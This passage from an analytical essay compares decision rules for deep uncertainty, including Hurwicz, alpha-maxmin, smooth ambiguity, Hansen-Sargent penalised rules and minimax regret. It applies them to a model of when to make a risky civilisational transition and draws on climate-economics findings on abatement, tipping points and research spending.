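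*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short proof that these mild conditions make everything between the best and worst cases irrelevant. Suppose there are three states, and one option has results (0, 1, 1) while another has results (1, 0, 0). Each option has the same result in the second and third states, so we can merge those states. The options become (0, 1) and (1, 0), which differ only in how the states are labelled, so they are equally good. For the same reason, (1, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 1), so (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) are equally good. Any option (0, x, 1) with x between 0 and 1 is no worse than (0, 0, 1) and no better than (0, 1, 1), so it is equally good too.

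In the timing problem, this makes a date that succeeds under 99 of 100 hypotheses no better than one that succeeds under only one. It also conflicts with a stronger principle of dominance. The option (0, 1, 1) is at least as good as (0, 0, 1) in every state and better in one, so surely it should rank higher.

Gustafsson (2022) turns this conflict into an impossibility theorem in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*. No rule can satisfy all five of its conditions, which are strong dominance, transitivity, symmetry between states, indifference to splitting states and indifference to added options. The Hurwicz and maxmin rules violate strong dominance, while leximin violates indifference to splitting. Gustafsson uses the theorem to defend the old rule of giving every state equal probability. Critics object that this rule depends on how one divides the states,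 but Gustafsson argues that every plausible rule does. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that many of the five conditions are disputed. Some theorists, for example, think a risk-averse person may violate strong dominance.

Indifference to splitting has some appeal here, because the delay ranged from 15 to 27 years depending on whether probability was spread evenly over h, its logarithm or its reciprocal. But a planner who thinks certain failure is less plausible than the reference values is not completely ignorant, and these axioms don't let the planner use that knowledge.

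### Where alpha comes from

Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gives axioms for more general sets of priors, for every α except one half. The paper also examines a well-known weakness of the rule, that several values of α can describe the same preferences. In Hartmann's example, a person with α = 3/4 and a set of priors of radius 1/8 ranks every option the same way as someone with α = 1 and a radius of 1/16.

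The same thing happens with A and B. A planner who uses α = 0.75 and allows A a probability between 30 and 70 percent scores every date the same as one who uses the maxmin rule and allows it between 40 and 60 percent, and both wait 29.6 years. An observer can't tell moderate caution about a wide range from extreme caution about a narrow one, which undermines the usual claim that the set describes the evidence and α describes the person's attitude.

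This is a bigger problem for someone studying behaviour than for someone giving advice. Hartmann shows that fixing α makes the set unique, but a planner can instead determine the set from evidence first and then choose α. The planner still needs a reason to choose one value of α over another.

One reason might come from treating α as a belief. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, Strat proposed reading α as the decision-maker's own probability that the ambiguity will resolve unfavourably. This reading can give inconsistent beliefs when different dates have different worst cases. With A and B and α = 0.6, the planner judges a 20-year delay as if A had a 60 percent chance of being true, and a 40-year delay as if B did. The date of the transition doesn't affect which hypothesis is true, so these can't both be the planner's beliefs.

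Binmore (2015) argues in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* that only α = 0.5 is rational. Suppose an event E has a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. One bet pays out on a fair coin toss, and another uses one fair coin if E happens and a different fair coin if it doesn't. Binmore thinks a rational person should be indifferent between the bets. His method adds the lowest chances of the two ways to win the second bet, which gives 0.3, and then the highest, which gives 0.7. The weighted average of these totals equals the first bet's 0.5 only if the weights are equal.

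But 0.3 combines the lowest probability of E with the lowest probability of not-E, and no single distribution contains both. A planner who calculates the chance of winning separately under each distribution gets 0.5 every time, whatever α is. The small model also treats each distribution separately, so Binmore's argument does not determine α there.

Sometimes the exact value of α is unimportant. In a worked problem in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013), the Hurwicz rule selects the same action for every α below about 0.9999. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst in the face of uncertainty* (2024) proposes a rule without α, which ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good in both the worst and best cases. In the example ranges, this rules out every date before 15.0 years or after 20.3 years and leaves the dates in between unranked.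 If the set includes certain failure, though, the worst cases all tie and the ranking again depends only on the best case.

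## Graded aversion to ambiguity: smooth and penalised rules

The maxmin and Hurwicz rules use only the worst and best results for each date. Expected value uses every hypothesis, but it treats a doubtful probability exactly like a known one. An intermediate family of rules averages over all the hypotheses and gives extra weight to those under which the chosen date does badly. The planner can set the amount of extra weight.

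### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed the best-known rule of this kind. In the timing problem, the planner gives each hypothesis i a weight w_i and picks the date that maximises

Σ w_i f(S_i(T))

where S_i(T) is the chance of success under hypothesis i and f is an increasing function. If f is a straight line, this is expected value. If f is concave, raising a chance of success from 50 to 60 percent counts for more than raising one from 80 to 90 percent, so the planner favours dates whose chance of success varies less between hypotheses.

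The rule separates attitude to ambiguity from attitude to risk. Risk aversion enters through the ordinary utility function, which values the outcomes before f applies. Risk aversion makes no difference in the small model, so f expresses only attitude to ambiguity there.

A working paper of the same title, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), derives the rule from three main assumptions. First, people maximise expected utility when they know the odds. Second, they do the same when they bet on which odds are right, though perhaps with more caution. Third, they value an ordinary option as a bet on which odds are right, which pays whatever the option would be worth to them under each set of odds. The function f is concave when people are more cautious about which odds are right than about a lottery. For example, someone might put a 20 percent chance on a certain expert being the best informed,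 but trust that number less than a 20 percent chance in a lottery.

### How aversion moves the date

With equal weights on hypotheses A and B, a linear f gives a delay of 14.9 years and a logarithmic f gives 21.6 years. As f becomes more sharply curved, the delay approaches the maxmin delay of 29.6 years.

After a wait of 14.9 years, the chance of success is about 62 percent under A and 80 percent under B. Waiting 21.6 years instead narrows the gap, to 66 and 75 percent, and lowers the average by less than 0.2 percentage points.

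The planner behaves like a Bayesian who has shifted some weight to the hypothesis that is worse at the chosen date. Gollier (2009), in *Portfolio choices and asset prices*, gives the formula, in which each as-if weight is proportional to

w_i × f′(S_i(T))

at the chosen date. The slope f′ is steeper where the chance of success is lower. For a logarithmic f it equals 1/S, which makes the as-if weight on A 53.3 percent, and an ordinary expected-value planner with that weight would also wait 21.6 years. Gollier warns that these weights are not the person's beliefs, because they would be different for any other choice.

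This shift can also shorten the delay. Suppose the two hypotheses are A and the bad corner of the example ranges, which differs from A only in its background hazard, which is 0.01 instead of 0.001. The bad corner is worse at every future date and favours an earlier transition. At equal weights, the delay is 50 years with a linear f, 42 with a logarithmic f and 20.3 with the sharpest curvature. The same logarithmic f lengthened the delay by almost seven years when the hypotheses were A and B.

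This 42-year delay matches the one found earlier by putting the average hazard into the formula, because the logarithm of e^(−hT) is −hT, so averaging logarithms is the same as averaging hazards. A logarithmic f therefore exactly cancels the extra patience that comes from averaging survival curves.

Economists have found similar reversals elsewhere. Gollier describes an investor who holds one unit of an ambiguous asset when mildly averse to ambiguity, 1.2 units when strongly averse, and 1.33 in the limit. Insurance economists study "self-protection", which means spending money or effort to make a loss less likely, much as a civilisation does when it delays to prepare. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, found conditions under which ambiguity aversion reduces self-protection. Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence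 on Insurance and Prevention*, found that ambiguity aversion usually increases self-protection if people make the effort one period before the uncertainty resolves.

### An opponent who pays to tilt the weights

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent reached a closely related rule from engineering, where designers want a control system to work even if their model of the machine is slightly wrong. The planner imagines an opponent who replaces the weights w_i with less favourable weights q_i, but who must pay for the change. The price is θ for each unit of relative entropy, the measure of distance between distributions used earlier to build ambiguity sets. For each date, the opponent picks the q_i that minimise

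Σ q_i S_i(T) + θ Σ q_i ln(q_i/w_i)

and the planner then picks the date at which this minimum is highest.

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, solve the opponent's problem in a few lines. Raising q_i slightly changes the total at a rate of S_i + θ ln(q_i/w_i) + θ. At the minimum this rate must be the same for every hypothesis, since otherwise the opponent could lower the total by moving weight from one to another. So ln(q_i/w_i) equals a constant minus S_i/θ, and because the weights must add up to one,

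q_i = w_i e^(−S_i/θ) / Σ_j w_j e^(−S_j/θ)

This is exponential tilting. Each weight shrinks by a factor that depends on how well the date does under that hypothesis. Putting these weights back into the opponent's total gives the date's score:

−θ ln Σ w_i e^(−S_i/θ)

The score ranks dates exactly as the smooth rule does with f(S) = −e^(−S/θ), so with this f the two rules are the same.

When θ = 0.2 and the delay is 15 years, the opponent raises the weight on A from 50 to 71 percent, which lowers the average chance of success from 70.9 to 67.2 percent. The penalty for this shift adds 1.8 points, so the delay scores 69.0. If the delay is 25.8 years instead, the chances of success under A and B are closer, so the opponent gains little by shifting the weight. It raises the weight on A only to 55 percent, and the score is 70.4, the highest for any delay.

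The next table gives the best delay for several values of θ, at equal weights. The second column shows how much caution each value implies. It gives the known chance of success that the planner would find just as good as an even gamble between a 50 percent and a 90 percent chance, which is the gamble a transition today offers if A and B are equally likely.

| Price θ | Known chance as good as the gamble | Delay, A or B (years) | Delay, A or the bad corner (years) |
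|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no aversion) | 70.0% | 14.9 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 68.0% | 20.4 | 44.5 |
| 0.5 | 66.1% | 22.8 | 40.6 |
| 0.2 | 61.3% | 25.8 | 33.5 |
| 0.05 | 53.5% | 28.4 | 23.1 |
| Close to zero (maxmin) | 50.0% | 29.6 | 20.3 |

The rule's effect depends on what the opponent can tilt. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, distinguish tilting the weights on the hypotheses, as here, from tilting the overall probabilities of the outcomes. Strzalecki (2007), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, shows that in Savage's framework, tilting the outcome probabilities has the same effect on choices as more risk aversion. In the small model, an opponent who tilts the overall chance of success therefore lowers every date's score but leaves the best delay at 14.9 years.

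### The general form

Maxmin and the penalised rule are both cases of what economists call variational preferences. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, give each option the score

min over p of { E_p[u] + c(p) }

where p is any probability distribution and c(p) is what an opponent would pay to use it. If c is θ times relative entropy, this is Hansen and Sargent's rule. If c is zero inside some set of distributions and infinite outside it, the rule is maxmin. The axioms leave the shape of c almost entirely open, so a planner who accepts them still has to choose one.

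Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, use this freedom to represent a planner who has several models and suspects that all of them are wrong. For each model, the planner also considers nearby distributions, adding a penalty for departing from the model, and judges an option by the lowest total of expected utility and penalty across all the models. For A and B, this lowers the value of every date but leaves the maxmin ranking unchanged, so the delay is 29.6 years whatever the size of the penalty. Concern about misspecification could change the date if the years before the transition also counted, because there would then be more than two outcomes.

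### Setting the degree of aversion

Strzalecki reads θ as the decision-maker's trust in the original probabilities. A high θ means high trust, and an infinite θ gives expected utility. He suggests measuring it with Ellsberg's urns. A person states what sure payment they would accept instead of a bet on the urn with known contents, then does the same for the urn with unknown contents. The larger the gap between the two payments, the lower the person's θ.

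Researchers dispute whether such a number means anything outside the laboratory. Larry Epstein argued in 2010 that some Ellsberg-style thought experiments cause problems for the smooth model. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply, argues that the model handles them naturally and that they don't undermine the prospect of calibrating people's attitudes to ambiguity.

Even a well-measured θ may not carry over to another decision. The penalty for tilting the weights by a given amount is the same whatever is at stake, but the tilt does more damage when the stakes are high. With A and B at equal weights, θ = 0.2 gives a delay of 25.8 years when success is worth 1. The delay is 29.1 years if success is worth 10, and 15.3 years, almost the same as with no aversion, if it is worth 0.01. Hansen and Miao found this problem when they divided a decision into shorter and shorter periods. The stakes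 in each period shrank while the penalty stayed fixed, which eventually left no caution. They suggest lowering the penalty in proportion to the length of the period.

A logarithmic f avoids this difficulty, because multiplying every chance of success by the same number doesn't change the choice. But it has a worse problem when success is impossible under some hypothesis, because every date then scores minus infinity and the rule, like maxmin, gives no answer. With an exponential f, such a hypothesis adds the same amount to every date's score, so it doesn't affect the choice.

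The earlier plausibility checks, which examine the as-if weights and how easily data could distinguish them from the original weights, do little to narrow the choice of ambiguity aversion for A and B. The as-if weight on A rises only from 50 percent with no aversion to 57 percent at the maxmin extreme, yet the delay doubles over that range.

### What the rules add to a prior, and what they still need

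In any single decision, graded aversion adds nothing to a prior, since a Bayesian with slightly different weights would choose the same date. But no single prior would reproduce the planner's choices across decisions, because the planner shifts weight towards whichever hypothesis is worse for the plan. With a logarithmic f and equal starting weights, the as-if weight on A is 53 percent when the alternative is B and 41 percent when the alternative is the bad corner.

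Aversion also makes the date less sensitive to the weights, which is probably its main practical attraction here.

| Weight on A | Linear f | Logarithmic f | Exponential f, θ = 0.2 | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 11 | 21 | 30 |
| 50% | 15 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
| 60% | 36 | 33 | 31 | 30 |

Two planners who disagree about A by 20 percentage points choose dates 36 years apart if they maximise expected value, but only about 11 years apart if they both use the exponential f with θ = 0.2. Using this f can therefore resolve much of their dispute about the date even if they still disagree about the evidence.

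Unlike maxmin, these rules also respond gradually to far-fetched hypotheses. Suppose the planner gives a weight of 95 percent to the reference values and 5 percent to the nearly hopeless case from the previous section (h = 0.01, k = 0.001, p0 = 1). The planner then waits 95 years under maxmin, 38 under the exponential f with θ = 0.2, 31 under the logarithmic f, and 24 under expected value. The 5 percent weight still adds 14 years under the exponential rule, so the planner needs a reason to choose 5 percent rather than 1 percent.

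The main weakness of the smooth and penalised rules is that they bring back the need to justify weights and also require a choice of how averse to be. Foundations for the smooth model don't remove this problem. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) derive the rule from preferences and study the special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. An insurer with thousands of similar policies can reasonably believe this, but a civilisation has less reason to, because it gets only one history and one attempt at the transition.

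### Whose aversion?

Individuals may be as averse to ambiguity as they like, but a planner who applies a concave f to everyone's survival has to justify it to other people. Ordinary risk aversion is usually justified by the fact that an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Nothing similar seems to justify the curvature of f, because only one hypothesis is true and people experience the transition's success or failure, not the spread of probabilities across hypotheses.

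In the working paper, Klibanoff and colleagues call the normative case for departing from Savage's sure-thing principle "debatable", although they think many people would stand by such choices after reflection. Barnett and colleagues, who apply penalised rules to climate policy, say that researchers should not impose a particular level of aversion on society, so they report results for several levels and leave the choice to the decision-maker.

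The best defence is to deny that f represents a taste. In Hansen and Sargent's interpretation, the opponent is a device for finding plans that still perform acceptably if the weights are somewhat wrong, and θ describes how far the planner trusts the weights. A government can use evidence to argue about that trust, but not about a taste. However, this defence justifies only as much aversion as the doubts about the weights can support, and it doesn't remove the trade-off. With equal weights on A and the bad corner, a planner who sets θ at 0.05 waits 23 years instead of 50. This raises the chance of success at the bad corner from 49 to 54 percent but lowers the overall chance, by the planner's own weights, from 63.6 to 60.7 percent.

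## What climate economics found with these rules

Climate economists have run the smooth and penalised rules in full numerical models of catastrophe, in which an economy grows, emits carbon and is damaged by the warming. The planner in these models decides how far to cut emissions (abatement) or how high to set a carbon tax. Like choosing a transition date, this is a decision about a possible catastrophe whose odds nobody knows, so the climate results are a useful check on the small model.

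### When aversion leads to more abatement

Greater aversion to ambiguity can favour either more or less abatement. Under the smooth rule, each hypothesis about the climate gives an expected welfare for every level of abatement. Millner, Dietz and Heal, in *Ambiguity and climate policy*, found that more aversion means more abatement if further emissions cuts always help most under the hypotheses where welfare is lowest, and less abatement if they always help least there.

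An ambiguity-averse planner dislikes a wide gap in welfare between hypotheses. Suppose cutting emissions lowers welfare by 2 units, before counting any damage it prevents. If the climate barely responds to carbon, welfare falls from 100 to 98. If it responds strongly, the cuts also prevent 7 units of damage, and welfare rises from 80 to 85. With equal weight on each hypothesis, the average gain is 1.5 units. The cuts also shrink the gap from 20 units to 13, which the planner counts as a further benefit.

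Millner and colleagues then measured the effect in DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the climate and the economy. The uncertain quantity was climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. They gave equal weight to 20 published probability distributions for it and compared two fixed schedules of emissions cuts with business as usual. Under Nordhaus's assumptions about damage, a schedule designed to hold carbon dioxide at twice its pre-industrial level was worth a permanent 0.63 percent rise in consumption to a planner with no ambiguity aversion, and 0.76 percent to a planner with five times the aversion that Millner and colleagues treat as representative.

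The assumed damage at high temperatures mattered far more. Nordhaus's formula puts the loss at 6.5 percent of world output for 5°C of warming. Millner and colleagues also tried a formula from the economist Martin Weitzman, which gives the same loss as Nordhaus's at 2.5°C but 25 percent at 5°C. With Weitzman's formula, the same emissions cuts were worth many times more, and ambiguity aversion could add a great deal to their value. The size of the effect therefore depends on a guess, because nobody has observed an economy in a world 5°C warmer.

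It also depends on the planner being unable to change course. Jensen and Traeger, in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, point out that a planner committed to a fixed schedule can't respond if the climate turns out to be very sensitive. In their version of DICE, the planner adjusts policy over time, learns about climate sensitivity from observed temperatures, and anticipates this learning. Moderately large ambiguity aversion then has an almost negligible effect on the best carbon tax. The effect is stronger, though still not dominant, when the atmosphere already holds far more carbon than the planner would have chosen.

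### The chance of tipping and the harm it does

A tipping point is an irreversible change in how the climate works, such as a large release of methane from thawing ground. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) adds to the DICE model a tipping point that is triggered when the temperature passes an unknown threshold. The possibility of tipping raised the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45 percent. For 2015, the tax was about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide without that possibility and about $14 with the most severe tipping points modelled.

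Lemoine and Traeger split the effect into two parts. First, an extra tonne of carbon makes tipping more likely, and if the climate tips, the planner loses the whole difference in welfare between the old climate and the new one. Second, the extra tonne may do more harm once the climate has tipped, because the same carbon may then cause more warming or stay in the air for longer. In their results, the first part was much larger.

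Lemoine and Traeger's planner is more averse to the poorly known odds of tipping than to ordinary year-to-year changes in temperature. Even extreme aversion to those odds raised the 2015 carbon tax by only 6 percent. It raised the 2050 tax by 7 percent if tipping would leave carbon in the air for longer and by 12 percent if tipping would strengthen the warming. Lemoine and Traeger published the ambiguity results in *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016), which reports that aversion raises the tax "only by a small amount".

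The range of possible thresholds mattered at least as much as ambiguity aversion. The main results treat every threshold between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C as equally likely. Lowering the upper limit to 3°C raised the 2015 tax to as much as $16.50, while moving from no aversion to extreme aversion changed the near-term tax by less than $2. Raising the limit to 9°C brought policy closer to what it would be with no tipping point. A planner with vaguer beliefs about the threshold was less cautious, because a wider range puts less probability on the temperatures the world will actually reach.

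Lemoine and Traeger also show that aversion makes a planner care more about reducing a hazard when the hazard is small, as the yearly chance of tipping is, but can make the planner care less when it is large. To see why, suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the planner averages the square roots of these outcomes, then squares the average. A gamble that fails with probability p is then worth (1 − p)². Lowering p by one percentage point adds about 2 points of value when p is close to zero, 1 point when it is 50 percent, and 0.2 points when it is 90 percent. For a planner with no aversion, it always adds exactly 1 point.

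With a tenth root in place of the square root, which expresses much stronger aversion, the gain drops below 1 point once p passes 23 percent. The transition risk in the example ranges starts at 10 to 50 percent, so we can't assume that aversion would make a society spend more on reducing it. (This is a matter of how much to spend. In the small model, where only success counts, applying such a function to the final outcome leaves the best date unchanged.)

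Larger figures in this literature sometimes measure a different effect. Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, finds that uncertainty about tipping points adds 12 to 50 percent to the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of emissions. Titton compares uncertainty with complete information about the tipping point, while Lemoine and Traeger compare a planner who is averse to ambiguity with an equally uncertain planner who is indifferent to it.

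### Doubt about the cost of acting

Most of these studies treat the harm from carbon as ambiguous. Millner and colleagues warn that their conclusion may not hold if the cost of abatement is equally ambiguous. Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang tested this by making one quantity ambiguous at a time. In its summary of their paper, *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), the publisher KeAi gives the best cut in emissions, relative to business as usual, at one level of ambiguity aversion under the smooth rule.

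| Source of ambiguity | Best cut in emissions |
|---|---|
| None | 51.49% |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.93% |
| Economic damage from warming | 54.11% |
| Cost of abatement | 48.79% |

Doubt about damage adds 2.6 percentage points to the emissions cut, and doubt about cost removes 2.7. Two sources of doubt reinforce each other if they push in the same direction and offset each other if they don't. Liu and colleagues also find that the perceived relationships between the uncertain quantities can strengthen or weaken the result. A planner who suspects that others have exaggerated climate change or its damage may cut emissions much less, or not at all.

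So two ambiguity-averse governments could disagree about carbon policy without either being careless, because one may worry mainly about the climate and the other about the price of clean energy.

### Research into a breakthrough

Barnett and colleagues study a decision that looks more like preparing for a transition. In the 2026 version of their paper, the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary investment and research into a clean technology. A discovery would end emissions for good. More research makes an early discovery more likely, but the planner can't choose its date. The planner uses the penalised rule, where a smaller penalty on the imaginary opponent means the planner is more averse to ambiguity.

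Aversion affects research spending much more than emissions. In the full model, the stronger of the two main levels of aversion raises research spending from 0.63 to 3.34 percent of output but lowers emissions by only 9 percent. Most of the increase in research comes from doubt about the technology. With aversion to that doubt alone, research spending is 2.23 percent of output, compared with 0.71 percent with aversion only to doubt about damage and 0.64 percent with aversion only to doubt about how the climate responds to carbon.

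Barnett and colleagues then remove every other source of ambiguity and increase the aversion much further.

| Price the opponent pays | Research as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Infinite (no aversion) | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 1.51% |
| 0.05 | 2.83% |
| 0.01 | 2.88% |
| 0.009 | 2.43% |
| 0.008 | 2.00% |
| 0.007 | 1.55% |

Two forces produce this rise and fall. First, the opponent tilts the odds towards a late discovery, which makes research look like a poor investment. The median time to discovery rises from 33 years to 43 when the price is 0.1, and to 66 when it is 0.05. Ambiguity ordinarily discourages investment in this way, and *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions* shows that under quite general conditions it does so more than an equivalent risk.

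But a discovery also removes a major source of uncertainty. Aversion lowers the value of a world still waiting for the discovery much more than the value of a world that already has it, so a discovery becomes more valuable to an averse planner. This force is stronger than the discouraging one over most of the table. At the most extreme levels of aversion, the discouraging force becomes relatively stronger and research spending falls, though even in the last row the planner spends twice as much as one with no aversion.

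The tilted probabilities show roughly how pessimistic these planners are. The full model originally gives a 60 percent chance that the discovery comes before the planner learns how severe the damage will be. With a penalty of 0.05 on tilting the probabilities, that chance falls to 22 percent. Someone who finds this too pessimistic would use a higher penalty and spend less on research, but still more than a planner with no aversion.

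### The same tests on the transition date

The condition from Millner and colleagues applies to the small model almost unchanged, with waiting in place of abatement. With two equally weighted hypotheses, the starting point is the date with the highest average chance of success. Ambiguity aversion lengthens the delay if waiting another year beyond that date narrows the gap between the two chances of success, and shortens it if waiting widens the gap.

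Doubt about today's transition risk is the first case, because preparation removes more risk when the initial risk is higher. Doubt about the background hazard is the second, because a higher hazard does more harm the longer the planner waits. When the planner doesn't know whether k is 0.02 or 0.20, the gap widens for the first 12 years and narrows afterwards, so the direction depends on where the planner starts. The condition also explains why a logarithmic f lengthened the delay when the hypotheses were A and B but shortened it when they were A and the bad corner.

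The next table follows the approach of Liu and colleagues. In the first three rows, one parameter has two equally likely values and the others keep their reference values (h = 0.003, k = 0.06, p0 = 0.2). Delays are in years.

| Source of doubt | No aversion | Logarithmic f | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is 0.001 or 0.01 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 5.6 |
| p0 is 0.1 or 0.5 | 30.7 | 31.0 | 39.2 |
| k is 0.02 or 0.20 | 13.9 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
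| A or B is true | 14.9 | 21.6 | 29.6 |

Different sources of doubt therefore move the transition date in different directions, as they do in climate economics. Jensen and Traeger's finding that moderate aversion changes little holds only in the first three rows, where a logarithmic f moves the date by less than a year. With A and B, it adds almost seven years. The as-if weights shift by less than four percentage points in every row, but A and B differ sharply on whether waiting helps and their average is nearly flat, so a small shift in weight moves the date a long way.

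Jensen and Traeger insist on separating ambiguity from aversion to it, and the table shows the effect of each. A planner who knows that h is 0.003 waits 23.9 years. One who thinks h is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.01 waits 15.4 years without ambiguity aversion, and 5.6 years under the maxmin rule. Almost half of the total reduction comes from uncertainty about the hazard, in particular from a prior whose average hazard is higher than 0.003, and critics of ambiguity aversion would accept that part.

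The same distinction can change whether caution appears to shorten or lengthen the delay. When k is uncertain, the maxmin planner delays for 21.4 years, which is shorter than the delay chosen by a planner who knows k is 0.06 but longer than the delay chosen by one who averages over the same two values.

Lemoine and Traeger's separation of the chance of a catastrophe from its consequences also applies to the small model, where h, k and p0 determine the chances and v/V compares life before the transition with the value of success. As in their climate model, the chances matter most when the value of success is large. Doubt about consequences becomes important as that value falls towards a few hundred years of present life.

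The results on breakthrough research are harder to apply. Barnett and colleagues contrast their problem with choosing when to exercise an option, because their planner can only make the discovery more likely. A year of unsuccessful research costs money, but the planner can try again, which isn't possible after a failed transition. Their second force also depends on the discovery ending the exposure to climate risk. A successful transition would similarly end the background hazard, but nobody can be sure in advance that it will succeed. The results are therefore better evidence about how much to spend on preparation than about when to stop preparing.

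With h and p0 at their reference values, the worst-case delay in the small model also rises and then falls as the lowest plausible k drops, peaking at about 26.6 years. The pace of preparation causes this pattern, whereas in the climate model aversion itself makes the discovery more valuable.

### Where a transition differs from a carbon tax

A government that sets its carbon tax too low can raise it later, at some cost. Ambiguity aversion has a small effect in Jensen and Traeger's model partly because the tax can be changed later. A civilisation can revise a planned transition date until the date arrives, but it can't go back to preparing once it has made the transition. Jensen and Traeger's result is therefore weak evidence that ambiguity aversion would matter equally little for a transition.

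A climate planner can also approach a threshold gradually. In the tipping-point model, every temperature the world has reached without tipping is known to be safe. When Lemoine and Traeger remove the delay between emissions and warming, the best policy holds the temperature at the highest known safe level for most of the next century. With the delay, this strategy is not worthwhile because emissions have too little immediate effect on temperature.

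The small model has no safe level to stop at, because the transition happens all at once. A technology that arrives in stages might be closer to the climate case. In Gan's model of AI development, each gain in capability adds risk, so developers could in principle pause partway. Even then, an uneventful step would be reassuring only if harm showed up quickly, and the delay in the climate system is a reason not to assume it would.

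Climate economists also have 20 estimated distributions for climate sensitivity and the 144 climate models that Barnett and colleagues use, while nobody has produced comparable estimates for k. But this advantage is limited. Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, call climate change "fundamentally an 'out-of-sample' problem", because past observations do little to narrow predictions about rapid increases in greenhouse gases. Estimates of the economic damage from severe warming are nearly as speculative as estimates of the risk of an untried technology.

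The most important difference from the standard climate problem is that delaying a transition is itself dangerous. In the climate problem, the cautious choice costs money, and Millner and colleagues think their result may well hold more widely if that cost is less uncertain than the benefit. The equivalent assumption in the small model is that the planner knows the background hazard, h. With h fixed at 0.003 and the other two parameters anywhere in the example ranges, the delay under the worst-case rule is 67.2 years. Allowing h to be as high as 0.01 cuts it to 20.3 years. A planner who applied the precautionary conclusion from climate policy without considering how uncertain the danger of waiting is could therefore wait more than three times as long as the worst-case rule prescribes.

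Extreme aversion also has a different result when both choices are dangerous. In slides for a symposium on carbon prices, van der Ploeg (2017) considers a planner who gives some probability to climate-change deniers being right. With no aversion, optimal peak warming rises from 3.4 to 7 degrees as that probability increases. As aversion grows without limit, optimal peak warming returns to 3.4 degrees whatever the probability, so the planner acts as if the deniers were certainly wrong.

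With A and B, extreme aversion also makes the weights irrelevant, but the maxmin delay of 29.6 years lies between the delay the planner would choose if certain of A and the one they would choose if certain of B.

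## Minimising the greatest regret

The maxmin rule judges each date by its worst possible outcome, including losses that no choice of date could have prevented. Savage, whose axioms supply the usual argument for having a prior, objected to this pessimism. Dominitz and Manski trace the best-known alternative to Savage's 1951 review of Wald's book. This alternative judges each date by how far it could fall short of the best available choice, rather than by how bad the outcome could be.

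### Savage's rule

The regret of a date under a hypothesis is the gap between that date's chance of success and the highest chance any available date offers under the same hypothesis:

R_i(T) = [max over t of S_i(t)] − S_i(T)

The minimax-regret rule picks the date whose greatest regret across all the hypotheses is smallest. Like maxmin, it needs no probabilities.

An example adapted from *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) shows how maxmin and minimax regret differ. An investor can put any share x of a fund into a venture. If the whole fund goes in, the venture gains 10 in a good year and loses 1 in a bad one. The maxmin investor puts in nothing, because any investment could lose money. The regret from investing x is 10(1 − x) in a good year and x in a bad one. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at x = 10/11, so the minimax-regret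 investor puts in about 91 percent.

Choosing the date with the lowest average regret, instead of the one whose greatest regret is lowest, is equivalent to maximising expected value. A date's average regret is the average of the best attainable results minus the average result of that date, and that first average is the same for every date. Halpern and Leung (2013) note in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* that minimising expected regret under a single prior therefore ranks options exactly as expected utility does.

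For the timing problem, it makes more sense to read regret as Dominitz and Manski do, as a distance from the best attainable result, than as an emotion. Some theorists do treat it as an emotion. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, assumes that people regret a choice only if they later know that another would have been better, so what they expect to learn affects what they choose. This assumption fits experiments in which people prefer options that keep them from finding out what they missed. It does not suit the timing problem, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to feel regret, and people living after a successful transition might never learn whether another date would have been safer.

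### Where the two regrets meet

The best attainable chance of success is 84.7 percent under hypothesis A, by waiting 117.6 years, and 90 percent under hypothesis B, by making the transition today. The table gives regrets in percentage points, and its last column covers every combination in the example ranges.

| Delay (years) | Regret if A is true | Regret if B is true | Greatest regret in the example ranges |
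|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.7 | 0 | 47.2 |
| 20.3 | 19.3 | 13.8 | 19.3 |
| 24.9 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 29.6 | 14.4 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| 40 | 10.2 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

Waiting longer reduces the regret under A and increases it under B, and the two meet at 24.9 years. No other combination in the ranges gives a greater regret at that date, so 24.9 years is the minimax-regret delay for the full ranges as well as for A and B alone. (A is not always the hypothesis under which haste costs most. If the planner goes today, the greatest regret arises when h is 0.001, p0 is 0.5 and safety improves quickly, because a short wait would then have removed nearly all the risk.)

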